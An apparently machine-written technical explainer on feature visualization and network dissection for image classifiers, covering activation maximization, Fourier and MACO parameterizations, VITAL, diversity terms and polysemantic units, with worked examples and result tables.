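# Feature visualization and network dissection: finding out what units in image classifiers respond to

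## What a unit is and what it means to label one

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "labrador retriever" or "ski resort". The classic ones are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Training on labelled photographs sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. No programmer decides what each part of the network should respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

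Feature visualization and network dissection are two ways to find out what has to be in an image for a unit, which is one component of the network, to be strongly active. Feature visualization generates an image that activates the unit. Network dissection labels the unit with the name of a human concept, such as "lamp" or "striped".

In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at one orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents the search for a unit's preferred image as the same kind of experiment on an artificial network. Being able to inspect every weight gives the experimenter a large advantage over Hubel and Wiesel.

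### One image through a classifier

A colour image enters the network as a block of numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The first layer passes small filters over this block. Lecture slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, use an image 32 pixels high and wide and a filter of 5 × 5 × 3 weights. Lay the filter over a patch of the image, multiply its 75 weights by the 75 numbers underneath, add up the products and a constant, and the result is a single number:

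$$a = w^\top x + b.$$

The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A filter five pixels wide fits into 28 positions along a 32-pixel side, so the full pass yields a 28 × 28 grid called the filter's *activation map*. High values mark the places where the patch matches the pattern in the weights. Most networks then set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. Six filters give six maps, and the next layer's filters pass over this 28 × 28 × 6 stack of numbers as if it were an image.

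The filter uses the same weights at every position, which greatly reduces the number of parameters. Slides from UNC Charlotte give the figures for the first layer of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012. The layer has 96 filters, each with 363 weights and a constant. Each filter produces a 55 × 55 map, so the layer has 290,400 output values. It would need more than 100 million parameters if each value had its own weights, but sharing them reduces this to 96 × 364, or about 35,000.

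A filter in a later layer spans all the maps beneath it, so it can combine patterns. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a car-detecting unit fairly late in one network whose weights favour windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom. The maps also shrink along the way, because some filters move several pixels at a time and some layers keep only the largest value in each small block (pooling). The final layer has no positions left. It computes one raw score per class, the *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

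$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A rise in a class's probability does not by itself mean that the image contains more evidence for that class, because the probability, unlike the logit, also depends on the other classes' logits. If two classes have logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. If the second logit falls to −1, the first class's probability rises to 0.95, although its own logit is still 2. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, observe that suppressing the alternatives is often the easiest way to raise a class's probability.

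### The networks and the image collections

Four networks come up again and again in this literature:

- AlexNet is the oldest and shallowest, with five convolutional layers. Nguyen and colleagues use a version of it with the name CaffeNet.
- VGG-16 has sixteen layers with weights and uses small 3 × 3 filters throughout.
- GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, runs filters of several sizes side by side. Its layers have names like mixed4a.
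- ResNet has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, which makes very deep versions trainable. The number in ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 counts the layers.

Researchers usually train image classifiers on one of two collections. ImageNet has 1.2 million images in 1,000 object classes, and Places365 has 1.6 million images in 365 scene classes (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*). The choice affects the network's units as well as the classes it can output. Zhou and colleagues found that AlexNet had more units that matched high-level concepts when trained on scenes than when trained on objects.

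### Neurons, channels and units

Researchers use the terms for units inconsistently. Nguyen and colleagues note in a footnote that they use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) use "neuron" for a whole filter in a convolutional network together with its map, but they add that some researchers call the map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position within it.

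*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the filter. Strictly, a neuron is one cell of the cube, and a channel is the slice of cells that belong to one filter. The two are easy to confuse because the cells in a channel share their weights, so they respond to the same pattern in different places (apart from some oddities at the image's border). The online journal Distill therefore counts around 10,000 "unique neurons" in GoogLeNet, although the network evaluates each of them hundreds of times per image, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* points out.

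A *unit* is one channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of a layer without spatial positions, such as the logit layer. AlexNet's convolutional layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units.

### From a unit back to the pixels

The *receptive field* of a value in an activation map is the region of the input image that can influence it. In the first layer this is just the patch under the filter. Further up it grows, since each value draws on several values below, which draw on several more. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output. If layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and moves them $s_l$ positions at a time, then

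$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

After two layers of 3-wide filters, a pooling layer that halves the map (width 2, step 2) and one more layer of 3-wide filters, a unit's receptive field is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10 pixels wide. The field is far larger by the end of a real network. Araujo, Norris and Sim list 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. Input images are typically about 224 pixels wide, so the last convolutional units in a ResNet can respond to the entire image.

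A bright spot in an activation map is still a decent, though inexact, guide to which part of the image activated the unit, because pixels near the centre of the unit's receptive field have many more paths to it than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one.

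The *gradient with respect to the image* measures that influence for one particular image. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the unit's activation would change if that value rose slightly. This calculation holds the weights fixed, whereas training holds the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights.

Feucht and Bau give the example of a toy neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which outputs 0.666 on inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its gradient is its weights, so raising the third input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.101, while the second input has little effect. Another neuron in their example has a weighted sum of about −3, which ReLU turns into zero. Its gradient is also zero, so small changes to the inputs don't affect its output. In a deep network, the computer chains such steps together through all the layers. Feature visualization changes an image bit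 by bit in the direction of the gradient.

### What does this unit respond to?

Papers often describe both methods as ways to find what a unit "looks for", which is shorthand for the images, or parts of images, that make the unit's output high.

Attribution is the name for research on a different question. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert define it as the study of which part of an example is responsible for the network activating as it does. Its best-known product is the saliency map, a heatmap over one photograph that highlights the pixels that contributed most to the classifier's answer. A saliency map for a photograph of a labrador might light up the ears. It does not follow that the network has a unit for ears, or that such a unit would respond to a spaniel's. (Older papers sometimes use "feature visualization" for attribution, which is worth knowing when searching the literature.)

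Attribution estimates how much something contributed to the network's output on one image, whereas a label is supposed to describe a unit across images. Attribution can be applied to units as well as pixels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does this by multiplying a unit's activation by the rate at which the class score rises with it. This might show that a floppy-ear unit contributed a lot to "labrador retriever" on a particular photograph, but someone had to know beforehand that it was a floppy-ear unit.

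Suppose the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, its *dataset examples*, show birds on branches. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these photographs leave it unclear whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. An image generated from noise helps because whatever appears in it got there by raising the unit's activation. A person still has to interpret the image, and it shows only one extreme case of what the unit responds to.

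Network dissection scores each name it gives a unit by the overlap between the unit's active regions and the regions that people have marked with the concept. This makes it possible to compare thousands of units without anyone looking at pictures. But the name has to come from a fixed vocabulary, and Zhou and colleagues concede that a unit matching a concept outside their vocabulary will score poorly, however clear the concept is to a human. Even a rich vocabulary can give different units the same name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports several units in GoogLeNet that all fit the label "floppy ear" but seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them.

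### Units that resist a single label

Some units are *polysemantic*: they respond to several unrelated things, so no single name is right for them. Unit 55 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to check whether a subtle common property explained this, and concluded that it did not, because the generated images contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A unit that responds to one thing in several forms, such as a dog-head unit that is active for heads facing left and heads facing right, is not polysemantic. Network dissection keeps only the best-scoring concept for each unit, so it would give unit 55 a name that is at best partly true.

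Olah and colleagues suspect that polysemantic units come from *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many of them. Their evidence is the car unit mentioned above. GoogLeNet's next layer has no clean car unit, and the car signal is spread across several units that mainly respond to dogs. Later layers can separate the two again as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph. Superposition is an explanation of polysemanticity, not its definition, and the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways for a unit to become polysemantic. For instance, a layer with two units may hold just two features but represent each as a mixture of both units.

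That case suggests looking at mixtures of units. Write the activations of a layer's $n$ units at one position as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The space of all such vectors is *activation space*, and a *direction* in it corresponds to a weighted combination $v_1 a_1 + \dots + v_n a_n$. A single unit is the direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated an image for the sum of a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit and got a black-and-white mosaic. They also found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units did, which is some reason to keep studying units.

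A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network used to find better directions than random ones. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of numbers, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one image. Each number is a *latent* with its own direction in activation space. Researchers hope to separate a mixture of cats and cars into a cat latent and a car latent. Like units, latents have no names at first, so they still need to be labelled.

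### Images that fool the classifier

An *adversarial example* is an input built to make a classifier give a wrong answer. It is closely related to feature visualization because both can use the gradient with respect to the image. Nguyen and colleagues cite a case in which a change to a photograph of a school bus, too small to alter what a person sees, made the classifier return "ostrich". When feature visualization starts from noise without further precautions, it usually produces more noise, which activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing. High activation alone therefore does not make an image a good explanation of a unit.

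A good label for a unit might help an attacker choose what to paste in a copy/paste attack, which fools the classifier by pasting one natural image into another. Fooling it with faint pixel noise requires no understanding of what any unit responds to.

### Three claims in one label

Suppose somebody labels a unit "snow". A reader could take this to mean any of the following:

1. The unit is active where an image shows snow and inactive elsewhere.
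2. The classifier depends on the unit, for example to recognise ski resorts.
3. Adding snow to an image, or removing it, changes the classifier's answer.

Labelling methods supply evidence about when a unit is active, but that evidence can be one-sided. If the nine photographs that activate a unit most all show snow, then very strong activation goes with snow. Most snow may still leave the unit inactive, and weaker activations may go with something else. "White ground" might also be a better label than "snow", though the two labels agree on almost all ordinary photographs. Olah and colleagues complain that the field lacks clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a detector of some texture that merely correlates with the object.

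To find out whether the classifier depends on a unit, a researcher can force the unit's output to zero and measure what changes. This is called *ablation*. Feucht and Bau summarise such an experiment on a VGG-16 scene classifier, in which removing a single "snow" unit lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%, a large drop for one unit. The experiment doesn't show that "snow" is the right label, since accuracy would have dropped by the same amount if "white ground" were the better one. A unit with an accurate label may also be dispensable because other units duplicate it, as GoogLeNet's floppy-ear units might do for one another.

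Whether adding snow changes the answer depends on the whole classifier, so it can't be determined from this unit alone. The classifier might rely on snow through a dozen other units, or it might still answer "ski resort" after the snow is removed because of the chairlifts. If a unit tracks snow and matters for accuracy, it is plausible that pasting snow into a street scene will shift the answer. But it may not, because the pasted snow may look unlike anything in the training photographs, and the rest of the street may still keep the "ski resort" logit low.

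## Generating an image that strongly activates a unit

To generate an image for a unit, a researcher picks a number that the network computes, such as the sum of the unit's activation map, and starts from an image of random noise. The computer then changes the image slightly in the direction of that number's gradient, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. On its own, this loop produces static. Most papers on feature visualization are about how to avoid static without deciding in advance what the image will look like.

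### Choosing the number to maximize

Write $a(x)$ for the chosen number as a function of the image $x$, and $A_u(i,j)$ for the value at row $i$ and column $j$ of unit $u$'s activation map. These are the common choices:

| Objective | $a(x)$ | What the image tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| One position | $A_u(i,j)$ | One copy of the pattern, inside one receptive field |
| Channel | $\sum_{i,j} A_u(i,j)$ | The pattern repeated across the image |
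| Whole layer | $\sum_{u,i,j} A_u(i,j)^2$ | Exaggerated versions of whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class logit | $z_k$ | Evidence for class $k$ |
| Class probability | $p_k$ | Evidence for class $k$ and against the other classes |
| Direction | $\sum_{i,j}\sum_u v_u A_u(i,j)$ | A weighted mixture of units |

*Feature Visualization* uses the channel objective, which sums a channel's activation over all positions, for most of its images. Each extra copy of a pattern that activates the channel adds to the sum, so these images tend to repeat the pattern many times. An image full of eyes is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to groups of eyes rather than to a single eye.

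It isn't obvious whether to maximize a class's logit or its probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images from logits. The usual explanation is that the optimizer can raise a class's probability by suppressing the other classes, but *Feature Visualization* also considers the possibility that the softmax function is hard to optimize through. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximizing the logit for "hartebeest" will probably produce an image that also strongly activates "impala", since the two antelopes look alike. Such an image may not show what is particular to hartebeests, and maximizing the probability is one way to encourage those features.

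A direction is useful when the thing to visualize isn't a single unit. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained simple linear classifiers to separate ResNet-50's activations on photographs that contain a concept from its activations on photographs that don't. The weights of each classifier give a direction $v$. They then generated images to maximize

$$\frac{f(x)\cdot v}{\lVert f(x)\rVert},$$

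where $f(x)$ is the layer's activations written as one long vector. Dividing by the length means that making all the activations larger doesn't help. The image for their "car" direction appeared to contain vegetation and stretches of road, so the direction had probably picked up the surroundings of cars as well as cars. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this. Classifiers that they deliberately trained without any examples of the target concept were still right 74% of the time on average, against 81% for the normal ones.

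### Climbing the gradient, and the static that results

Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the problem in 2009 under the name *activation maximization*. In its plain form it is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the step size. The loop stops when the activation passes some threshold or after a fixed number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues show what this does to CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output. The final image activates the output strongly and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only coloured static.

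Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high consists of 150,528 numbers, and tiny changes to each of them, in the right direction, can add up to a large change in the activation. Photographs consist mostly of gradual changes across the image (low frequencies), with much less contrast between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). The gradient isn't restricted to gradual changes, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, note that it often has large high-frequency components.

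The network's architecture adds to the problem. Take a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. Some pixels fall under two placements of the filter and their neighbours fall under only one. If every weight is 1, and the gradient arriving at each of three outputs is also 1, then the gradient along the seven pixels underneath is

$$1,\;1,\;2,\;1,\;2,\;1,\;1.$$

Adding a multiple of this to the image produces stripes one pixel wide, or a checkerboard in two dimensions. Max pooling has a similar effect because it passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each block, so three of the four values in a 2 × 2 block receive no gradient. *Feature Visualization* identifies strided convolutions (filters that move several pixels at a time) and pooling as an important part of the cause, but says that nobody fully understands the static. Tuning the step size doesn't remove it.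 Running the loop for longer tends to bring out some of the genuine pattern, but the static still dominates.

### Penalties and random transformations

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for rough images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

A popular penalty is *total variation*, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, and the row 0, 1, 0, 1 has 3. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. However, total variation also penalizes real edges and fine textures such as fur, so a unit that responds to fur may get a smooth, misleading picture. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, is a modest improvement.

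Another remedy is to shift, scale or rotate the image at random before each step, so that the loop maximizes the average activation over many slightly altered copies:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. A checkerboard that lines up with the network's two-pixel steps stops lining up after a shift of one pixel, while a drawing of an eye is still a drawing of an eye. Google's DeepDream work of 2015 introduced the random shifts. (It also made the whole-layer objective famous.) Even small transformations help a lot. The price is a lower activation than an unrestricted search would reach, and some loss of any detail that really does depend on exact position, size or angle.

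Both remedies make small patches look more natural but do little for the image as a whole. The "bell pepper" image may now contain pieces of shiny green skin scattered everywhere but no whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network never learned the shape of a pepper, or whether this is a side effect of changing pixels one at a time. We can't tell from the image, because adding another piece of skin is an easy way to raise the activation in either case.

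### Learned image generators

In 2016 Nguyen and several co-authors replaced the hand-made penalties with a neural network that had learned to draw. Nguyen and colleagues describe the procedure in their survey:

1. Take the part of CaffeNet that turns an image into a code of 4,096 numbers.
2. Train a generator $G$ to turn such codes back into images. During this training a further network learns to tell $G$'s images from real photographs, which pushes $G$ towards realistic ones.
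3. Freeze $G$ and search for the code $h$ whose image activates the chosen unit most:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; a(G(h)) - R(h).$$

The search now covers only images that $G$ can generate, and one step in the input code changes many pixels together. The results have natural colours and whole objects, and they look far better than the images produced with penalties.

Images made with a generator are also harder to trust, because a feature of the image may come from the generator instead of the classifier. For example, the image for "bell pepper" may show one complete pepper only because the generator has learned to draw complete things. The images for a unit were also not very varied, and they resembled the nine real images that activate it most.

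A follow-up in the same line of work, Plug and Play Generative Networks, dealt with variety by treating the process as sampling from a probability distribution. If $y$ is the chosen class, then $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and each step becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + N(0, \varepsilon_3^2).$$

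The $\varepsilon_1$ term moves the image towards the class, and the $\varepsilon_2$ term moves it towards realistic images. The last term adds random noise so that repeated runs produce different images. Older methods fit the same formula with cruder versions of $p(x)$. For example, using a smoothness penalty is equivalent to assuming that all smooth images are realistic. The trade-off is that with a better model of realistic images, one can attribute less of the final picture to the classifier.

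### Adjusting waves instead of pixels

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) did without a learned generator and changed the coordinates of the search. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies (the *Fourier basis*), so the loop can adjust the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. *Feature Visualization* scales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy. In photographs the strength of a wave falls off roughly as one over its frequency, so a simple version of the scaling is

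$$c_f = \frac{\theta_f}{f},$$

where $c_f$ is the strength of the wave with $f$ cycles across the image and $\theta_f$ is the parameter that the loop adjusts.

Let $g_f = \partial a / \partial c_f$. By the chain rule the gradient for $\theta_f$ is $g_f / f$. A step of plain ascent therefore changes $\theta_f$ by $\varepsilon g_f / f$, and it changes the wave itself by

$$\Delta c_f = \frac{1}{f}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon g_f}{f} = \frac{\varepsilon g_f}{f^2}.$$

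For equal gradients $g_f$, the wave with frequency 8 moves only 1/64 as much as the wave with frequency 1. The usual optimizer, Adam, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. This cancels one of the two factors of $f$, so the frequency-8 wave moves about 1/8 as much. In both cases, broad shapes form first, and fine detail builds up only over many steps in the same direction.

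Colours need similar treatment. Red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so changing one alone gives garish results. The remedy is to measure the correlations between the three colours in the training images, factor the resulting 3 × 3 matrix with a Cholesky decomposition, and use the factor to define three uncorrelated colour coordinates.

Unlike a penalty, a change of coordinates leaves every peak of $a(x)$ where it was. It changes only the path the search takes, and therefore which peak it is likely to reach. Sharp edges can still form if the gradient consistently favors them, which is an advantage over blurring, but so can static. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to better images. With ordinary ascent, images keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it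 is merely slow. Yet the new coordinates seem to reduce static even without any other remedy.

### The 2017 recipe

The article's standard images combine the new coordinates with random transformations. The loop runs for 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, in the colour-decorrelated Fourier basis. At each step it applies these operations to the image, in this order, before computing the activation:

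1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn from 1, 0.975, 1.025, 0.95 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Researchers still use variants of this method on networks of moderate size. Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, applied it to a network with four convolutional layers that counts bacterial colonies. They kept the learning rate of 0.05, cut the run to 512 steps and generated eight images per filter. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the same family of transformations for their directions in ResNet-50.

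### Units with more than one peak

Gradient ascent climbs to a peak, and a unit can have several. Take a toy "image" that consists of two numbers, $x_1$ for the amount of cat and $x_2$ for the amount of car, with $|x| \le 1$. Let a polysemantic unit have the activation

$$a = \max(3x_1, 4x_2).$$

At the starting point (0.8, 0.2), the two terms are 2.4 and 0.8. Only the first counts, so the gradient is (3, 0). Ascent raises $x_1$ until the point reaches the edge of the circle, then moves it along the edge to (1, 0), where the activation is 3. Ascent never reaches the higher peak, an activation of 4 at (0, 1), because the gradient doesn't depend on cars anywhere along the path. Someone who saw only the final image would label the unit "cat".

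A few more random starting points would solve the problem in the toy example, but they mostly don't in real networks. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) cites Erhan's finding that different random starts usually lead to the same image.

*Feature Visualization* instead generates several images at once and adds a *diversity term* that penalizes similarity between them. For image $m$, compute the Gram matrix of a layer, which records how strongly each pair of units $u$ and $v$ is active in the same places:

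$$G^{(m)}_{uv} = \sum_{i,j} A^{(m)}_u(i,j)\,A^{(m)}_v(i,j).$$

Then flatten each matrix into a vector and add up the negative cosine similarities over all pairs of images:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n \neq m} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G^{(m)})\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G^{(n)})}{\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G^{(m)})\rVert\,\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G^{(n)})\rVert}.$$

The loop maximizes this measure of difference together with the activations. The Gram matrix sums over positions, so moving the same dog to another corner of the image barely increases the measured difference.

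The toy example also shows how the term can go wrong. Suppose one image stays at (1, 0), a second starts just above it on the circle, and we subtract $\lambda$ times the cosine of the angle $\phi$ between them from the second image's activation. Near the cat peak, the second image's objective is $(3 - \lambda)\cos\phi$, so it moves away only if $\lambda$ is greater than 3. With $\lambda = 4$, it moves away, and at about 37 degrees the car term takes over. The image then moves past the car peak, because the extra dissimilarity outweighs the lost activation, and stops at (−0.71, 0.71), where the activation is only 2.8. The final image contains the car and a negative amount of cat that has nothing to do with the unit.

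Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report a similar problem in practice, where unrelated features such as eyes can appear only because they make the images differ. Even so, the diversity term changed how they interpreted several units in GoogLeNet.

- **Unit 143 of mixed4a.** The single image shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. The diverse images include some without eyes and one with upward curves, so dog fur is the better guess. Dataset examples broadly agree, and they include a spoon with a colour and texture like fur.
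- **Unit 9 of mixed5a.** The diverse images show several types of ball. The term doesn't separate them cleanly, though, into a soccer ball in one image and a golf ball in another.
- **Unit 55 of mixed4e.** The diverse images of this polysemantic unit show cats, foxes and cars.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* uses real images to produce varied visualizations of the same unit. For an output class, it takes the roughly 1,300 training images, records each one's 4,096 activations in a late layer, reduces these to two dimensions and sorts the images into ten clusters. It then averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and starts a separate ascent from each blurry average. For "grocery store" this produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. The network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first for some of the fruit images and "grocery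 store" second. Units in the first two layers of CaffeNet showed no clear variety, and the differences between clusters grew from the third layer upwards.

Starting from clusters separates the types more naturally than a diversity term does, but this method can only start from types of image in the collection, so it loses some of the advantage of generating images.

### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

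Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the 2017 recipe fails on modern, deeper networks no matter how many transformations one adds. They generated images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer (a classifier that processes an image as a set of patches) and averaged the strength of each spatial frequency across them. The generated images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The same check on older networks such as VGG showed no such excess. The recipe slows the buildup of high frequencies, which was apparently enough for VGG but does not keep them out of images generated from very deep networks.

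Their method, MACO, takes the choice away. Each wave has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which says where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to the average over a collection of photographs and lets the loop adjust only the phases. With $r$ for the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ for the phases and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the operation that adds the waves up into an image,

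$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{photographs}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

The static can't build up, because the amount of each frequency never changes. Adjusting only the phases can still produce very different images, since an edge forms wherever the crests of many waves coincide. Fel and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase.

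MACO runs for 256 steps and uses only two transformations, a little random noise and a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average. It also averages the gradients from all the steps to find which parts of the image the loop worked on most, and fades out the rest.

To compare methods, Fel and colleagues generated images for 500 classes from each network and gave them to six other classifiers. These assigned 82 to 97% of the MACO images from a ResNet to the intended class, against 20 to 64% of the images from the 2017 method. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48 to 84% and 25 to 62%. MACO's advantage was much smaller on the FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs (242 against 258 for the vision transformer, where lower is better). People also predicted what activates a unit better with MACO images than with the older kind.

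In an ablation study on another vision transformer, MACO images reached an average logit of 5.1. Removing the transparency mask, crops and noise raised the average to 11.7 but made the images less like real photographs. The image that activates a unit most therefore differs from the one people find informative, and every method in this section gives up some activation to produce a readable image.

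MACO also has a drawback, because it gives every image the same contrast as the average photograph at each scale. It therefore can't produce a plain blue image for a unit that responds to plain blue sky, and the transparency mask can hide only some of the clutter. Fel and colleagues concede that a visualization may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a strange feature that a network has picked up.

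### Matching real activations: VITAL

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match distributions of activations instead of maximizing the unit's activation. They collect reference images that the unit responds to, record the activations these produce in several layers, and adjust the generated image until its activations have the same distribution. For an output class, the reference images are a random selection from that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of training images that activate it most.

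The comparison sorts the values in each activation map. Suppose a map has the values 9, 1, 7, 0 for the generated image and 0, 4, 0, 2 for a reference image. Sorted from the top, these are 9, 7, 1, 0 and 4, 2, 0, 0. The method pairs them by rank, so the 9 gets the target 4, the 7 gets the target 2, and the 1 and the 0 both get the target 0. The loss is the average squared difference:

$$\frac{(9-4)^2 + (7-2)^2 + (1-0)^2 + (0-0)^2}{4} = 12.75.$$

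Lowering this loss reduces the two large values. An image full of repeated eyes, which scores well under the channel objective, scores badly here unless the reference images are also full of eyes. The pairing does not depend on where in the map each value sits. This may be one reason VITAL has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, although Görgün and colleagues say all the other methods do too.

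Matching real images brings back the problem of the bird and the branch, because if every reference patch for a beak unit has grass behind it, the generated image will contain grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts at the chosen unit and works backwards, dividing its activation among the values that contributed to it. Görgün and colleagues give an example from ResNet-50 in which a background activation was high for an animal photograph but almost irrelevant to a unit for ears. If the attribution method assigns relevance incorrectly, the generated image can be misleading too.

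The VITAL paper compares its method with the 2017 method ("Fourier" below), MACO and DeepInversion, an older method that works only for output classes. The table gives the percentage of class images that the visualized network classified correctly, and the same percentage for CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text.

| Method | ResNet-50, own answer | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-L-16, own answer | ViT-L-16, CLIP |
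|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21 | 7 | 25 | 2 |
| MACO | 29 | 13 | 44 | 4 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | 30 | – | – |
| VITAL | 100 | 67 | 100 | 68 |
| Real photographs | – | 69 | – | 65 |

VITAL's images are clearly more recognisable, and 58 participants in a user study thought so too. But the table shows that CLIP did slightly better on VITAL's images for the vision transformer than on real photographs. A high CLIP score therefore suggests that a picture looks typical of its class, but is little evidence that it is faithful to the network.

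The figures for MACO are also surprisingly low. Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised at least 82% of their MACO images from a ResNet, but here ResNet-50 recognises only 29% of the images made to activate its own outputs. The networks and settings differ (images are 224 pixels here and 512 in the original), so the results don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest MACO's performance depends heavily on how it is run.

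VITAL's pictures are better, but they show what is typical of the real images that strongly activate a unit. They are therefore less likely to reveal a response to something that no photograph in the collection contains. Finding such responses was one of the original reasons for generating images. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate an image for a class, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. For a unit inside the network, VITAL takes two to three minutes.

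### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Its layers repeatedly mix information between tokens. It has no sliding filters and so, strictly, no channels, but Zhu and Cangelosi use the closest equivalent. They treat the values of the same entry in every token's list as an activation map and maximize their total. The rest of the procedure is the same as for a convolutional network. They ran 1,000 steps in the Fourier basis with random shifts, scalings and rotations.

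For output classes such as "ladybug" and "pineapple", all four of their networks gave images with recognisable colours and textures, but the vision transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear boundaries between objects. Inside the transformer, the first two layers gave dots, lines and stripes, and by the fifth layer the patterns were complex and spread over the whole image. They compared the images by eye, so it is hard to tell how much of the diffuseness comes from the transformer and how much from their Fourier method, which Fel and colleagues had already found inadequate for such networks.

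Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, offer a better test. For each of 1,000 photographs, they found the six units that contributed most to the classifier's answer and used MACO to generate an image that maximized the sum of those six activations. They then checked whether the classifier gave the generated image the same class as the photograph. They repeated the procedure with sparse autoencoder latents in place of units.

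| Network | Same class, from units | Same class, from latents |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

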